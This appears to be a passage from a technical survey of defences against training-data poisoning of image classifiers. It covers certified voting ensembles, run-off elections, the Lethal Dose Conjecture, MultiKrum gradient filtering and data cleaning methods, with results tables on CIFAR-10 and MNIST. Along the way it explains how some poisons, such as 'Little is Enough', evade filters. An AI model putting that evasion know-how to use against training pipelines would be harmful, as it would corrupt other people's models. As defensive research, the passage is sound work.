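A victim can also leave the poisons in and limit what each one can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every test image. The part an image goes to depends only on the image. In the experiments, it is the remainder when the sum of the image's pixel values is divided by $k$. An attacker who adds one image therefore changes only one part and can sway at most one vote on each test image.

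This gives a guarantee that holds for any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result can't change as long as the number of corrupted models is less than

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a cat, with 31 votes for "cat" and 12 for "dog". If corruption switches nine votes from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still leads by 22 to 21, so the picture has a certificate for nine changes to the training set. Certified accuracy at nine changes is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate for nine or more changes.

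More parts allow larger certificates, but each model then has fewer images to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 training images:

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes certified for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
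| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20 | 44.52 | None |

On MNIST, which needs relatively little training data, splitting the training set into 3,000 parts still gave 93.36% accuracy, and half the test images were certified against at least 509 changes to the training set.

Lu and colleagues tested the vote against Gradient Canceling on MNIST with a budget of 0.8%, chosen to roughly match the number of changes certified for half the test images. The vote reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 2.77 points to 1.66 with 1,200 parts and to 1.52 with 3,000. The drops with the vote are measured from its own clean accuracy, which is lower than a single model's, so the table gives accuracies in percent before and after poisoning.

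| Model | Single model | Vote of 1,200 | Vote of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 → 84.10 | 91.33 → 86.65 | 89.97 → 85.76 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04 → 95.79 | 94.65 → 93.36 | 92.37 → 91.20 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13 → 96.36 | 95.53 → 93.87 | 93.15 → 91.63 |

Voting improved accuracy under attack only for logistic regression. The attacked convolutional network would have had 96.36% accuracy without the defence and 93.87% with it. At this budget, voting is worthwhile for a network only if the victim needs the guarantee or fears a much stronger attack.

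### Certifying against the 2025 budget

Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of 40,000 images. If each altered image corrupts a different part of the training set, the winning class needs a lead of more than 2,000 votes, which requires more than 2,000 parts. Each part would then have fewer than 20 images, or fewer than two per class, and even models trained on 50 images were right only 23% of the time. With only slightly more than 2,000 parts, the models would also have to agree almost unanimously.

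The guarantee is weaker if the assignment depends on pixel values, as in Levine and Feizi's experiments. Altering an image can then move it from one part to another, which counts as one removal and one addition and can corrupt both parts. A guarantee against 1,000 altered images would therefore require more than 4,000 parts with fewer than ten images each. A victim could avoid this by assigning images by their position in the dataset, but only if the attacker can't add, remove or reorder any.

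The 2025 attack reduced an undefended classifier to 78% accuracy, while the 50-part vote reached only 70.16% on clean data. Part of this gap comes from the older network used in the voting experiment, but a victim who adopted the vote to stop the attack would lose more accuracy than the attack takes away.

The guarantee is also stricter than a victim of this attack needs. It allows the attacker to use the whole budget separately on each test image, whereas someone trying to lower overall accuracy has to use one set of poisons for all of them. It also assumes that a single poison can control the vote of the model trained on it for any image. The vote's accuracy might therefore fall much less in practice than the guarantee allows, as it did on MNIST, where Gradient Canceling lowered it by less than two points on either network.

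### The best guarantees on CIFAR-10

Later work gets larger certificates from the same number of parts. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) puts each image into several overlapping parts, which requires training many more models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) needs less computation. It adds a second round of voting in which every model chooses whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. This round also counts models that prefer a class outside the top two, which an ordinary vote ignores.

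Suppose the first round gives "cat" 22 votes and "dog" 16, with 12 for other classes. A plain vote would certify at most three changes. If ten of the 12 models that voted for other classes prefer "cat" to "dog", the second round ends 32 to 18, and "cat" can withstand about seven changes. The attacker might instead try to eliminate "cat" in the first round or get a different opponent into the second, so the certificate is the smallest number of changes that could make any of these attacks succeed.

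The highest certified accuracies that seem to have been published for CIFAR-10, when the attacker may change both images and labels, come from this method:

| Version | Parts | Changes covered | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-off with extra training of each model | 50 | 10 | 60.89 |
| Run-off with extra training of each model | 50 | 20 | 46.95 |
| Run-off | 250 | 10 | 46.14 |
| Run-off | 250 | 60 | 12.39 |

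Twenty changes mean 20 added images, a budget of 0.04%, or ten altered ones. By the same count, the 2025 attack made 2,000 changes.

Voting defences may fall short because of a limit that applies to every defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best possible method needs $n$ clean images to classify a test image correctly, no defence can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisons among $N$ training images. They prove this for several simple problems. In one, the images already fall into separate groups, and the learner only has to learn each group's name. With ten groups, it needs on the order of ten labelled images to be likely to see one from a given group. An attacker who controls the labels of that group, a tenth of the data, can give it any name.

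Their general argument compares two sources of data. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean images to tell the sources apart. An attacker who alters $\delta N$ images on average can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other. This is Huber's problem again, except that the limit is now set by how much data a learner needs.

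By this rule, withstanding 1,000 poisons among 40,000 images would require a method that can learn from about 40 images, give or take a constant factor. Voting comes within a constant factor of the limit if its models use data as efficiently as possible, so models that learn from less data should give better defences. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on more varied random distortions of each image. Their models needed half as much CIFAR-10 data for the same accuracy, and the number of changes the defence was certified to withstand roughly doubled.

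Features learned from trusted images might help much more. To defend against attackers who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi let all the models share features learned from the whole unlabelled training set. With 50 labelled images each, single models reached 75.83% accuracy instead of 23.20%. The vote of 1,000 models reached 89.02%, and half the test images were certified against at least 392 wrong labels. That guarantee fails against metagradient poisons because the attacker also alters the pixels used to learn the features. But a victim who learned the features from a separate, clean collection could avoid this weakness and might be able to certify some images at a 2.5% budget.

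### Guarantees without a partition

The certificate in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one wrong label is enough to flip a model's vote. The paper calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand, and finds that a few robust models can give stronger guarantees than a very large number of weak ones. The calculation applies to very wide networks and covers only poisons that change labels.

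*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies a single model by bounding what training could produce under any permitted poisoning. One experiment further trained a classifier on retinal scans in batches of 6,000. When about 500 scans per batch could be altered by more than 0.02 per pixel, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that of the original model. The certificate therefore covers many poisoned images only if each is altered very slightly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact answers about unmodified training by writing the whole procedure as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

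Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train models on random samples of the data, add noise to the pixels and labels, and average the predictions. Their guarantee depends on the number of poisons and on how far each one may move from its original. The noise can hide small changes to an image, but it can do little about metagradient poisons, whose pixels may take any valid value.

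### Discarding outlying gradients during training

Robust aggregation comes from distributed training, where many computers send in gradients and some may be malicious. The victim replaces the plain average with a rule that excludes outliers. Bouaziz and colleagues tested MultiKrum, in which the victim sets a fraction $f$ of malicious gradients to tolerate. With 100 gradients and $f = 0.1$, MultiKrum adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its 88 nearest neighbours, then averages only the 88 gradients with the smallest totals.

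The attacker in this 2024 study can make new poisons at every training step to imitate a harmful gradient, which gives it much more power than an attacker who must fix the poisons before training. The results therefore show how robust aggregation performs in a near worst case, and don't measure how well it would work against a fixed set of poisons.

Two crude attacks in the study try to reverse the average gradient or turn it at right angles to the clean one. With only a few poisons, this takes very long gradients, which MultiKrum finds easily. A third attack, "Little is Enough", shifts the clean average by a small multiple $z$ of each coordinate's usual spread. Suppose a network has $d$ weights and its clean gradients have a spread of $\sigma$ in every coordinate. A clean gradient then typically lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the average, while a poison with $z = 0.5$ lies half as far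 away and so looks more normal than the clean gradients do. The poisons still shift the average because they all push the same way at every step, whereas the random deviations of the clean gradients mostly cancel.

The table gives the share of poisons that got past MultiKrum on CIFAR-10 with $f = 0.1$.

| Attack | 1% of batch poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the gradient | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
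| Right-angle gradient | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| Little is Enough | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

MultiKrum fails against all three attacks when poisons make up 20% of each batch, because that exceeds the fraction it is set to tolerate. Poisons that get past the filter don't necessarily do much damage, though. Without a filter, "Little is Enough" needed only 1% of each batch to make most runs diverge. With MultiKrum, Bouaziz and colleagues report a drastic loss of accuracy at 5%. They conclude that the filter makes training more robust overall but slightly lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

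Switching to the Adam optimiser worked better, keeping the accuracy loss from 1% of poisons below one percentage point. Adam protected the model only because the attacker had to send images. When the same attacker could send arbitrary gradients instead, 1% was enough to hold accuracy at about 10%, the level of random guessing, even with Adam.

### Data cleaning in 2025 and 2026

Most recent cleaning methods address other kinds of poisoning. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) is an exception. It offers filters for Beta Poisoning, an accuracy-degrading attack, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But Beta Poisoning uses a simple heuristic instead of solving the bilevel problem, so success against it is weak evidence that a filter would work against optimised poisons.

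Many earlier cleaning methods need hundreds or thousands of images known to be clean, a problem that Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) address in *SAGE*. One method needs 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Checking images by eye is unreliable. In a study that *SAGE* cites, professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with slightly altered pixels and correct labels. Some methods also fail even when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set is poisoned.

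SAGE needs only a few dozen checked images, but some of them must be known poisons. The victim first trains a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. The victim then scores each unchecked training image with a weighted average of the verdicts (poison or clean) on the checked images, where a checked image of similarity $s$ has weight $e^{\tau s}$. For example, if $\tau = 5$ and an image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two known poisons and 0.3 and 0.2 to two clean images, the poisons have about 95% of the weight, so the image looks suspicious.

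On CIFAR-10, the defence SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of targeted attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues also tested SAGE on backdoors, but not on attacks that lower overall accuracy. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), which uses a pretrained model of images and text to separate poisoned data from clean, covers only backdoors.

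Another defence, AVATAR, repairs images instead of removing them. It adds random noise to every training image, then uses a pretrained image generator to clean up the result, which tends to remove faint patterns. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) tested AVATAR on unlearnable examples, with all of CIFAR-10 altered. Accuracy recovered to only 54.78% against the strongest attack in that comparison. The problem is much easier when 97.5% of the images are clean, but the repair might also blur useful detail in those images.

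Metagradient poisons may be easier to detect than the ones these defences were built for. A pretrained classifier might flag many of them because the picture and label don't match. An attacker who expected such a check could limit the changes to each image and keep the original labels, but the poisons would then probably lower accuracy less.
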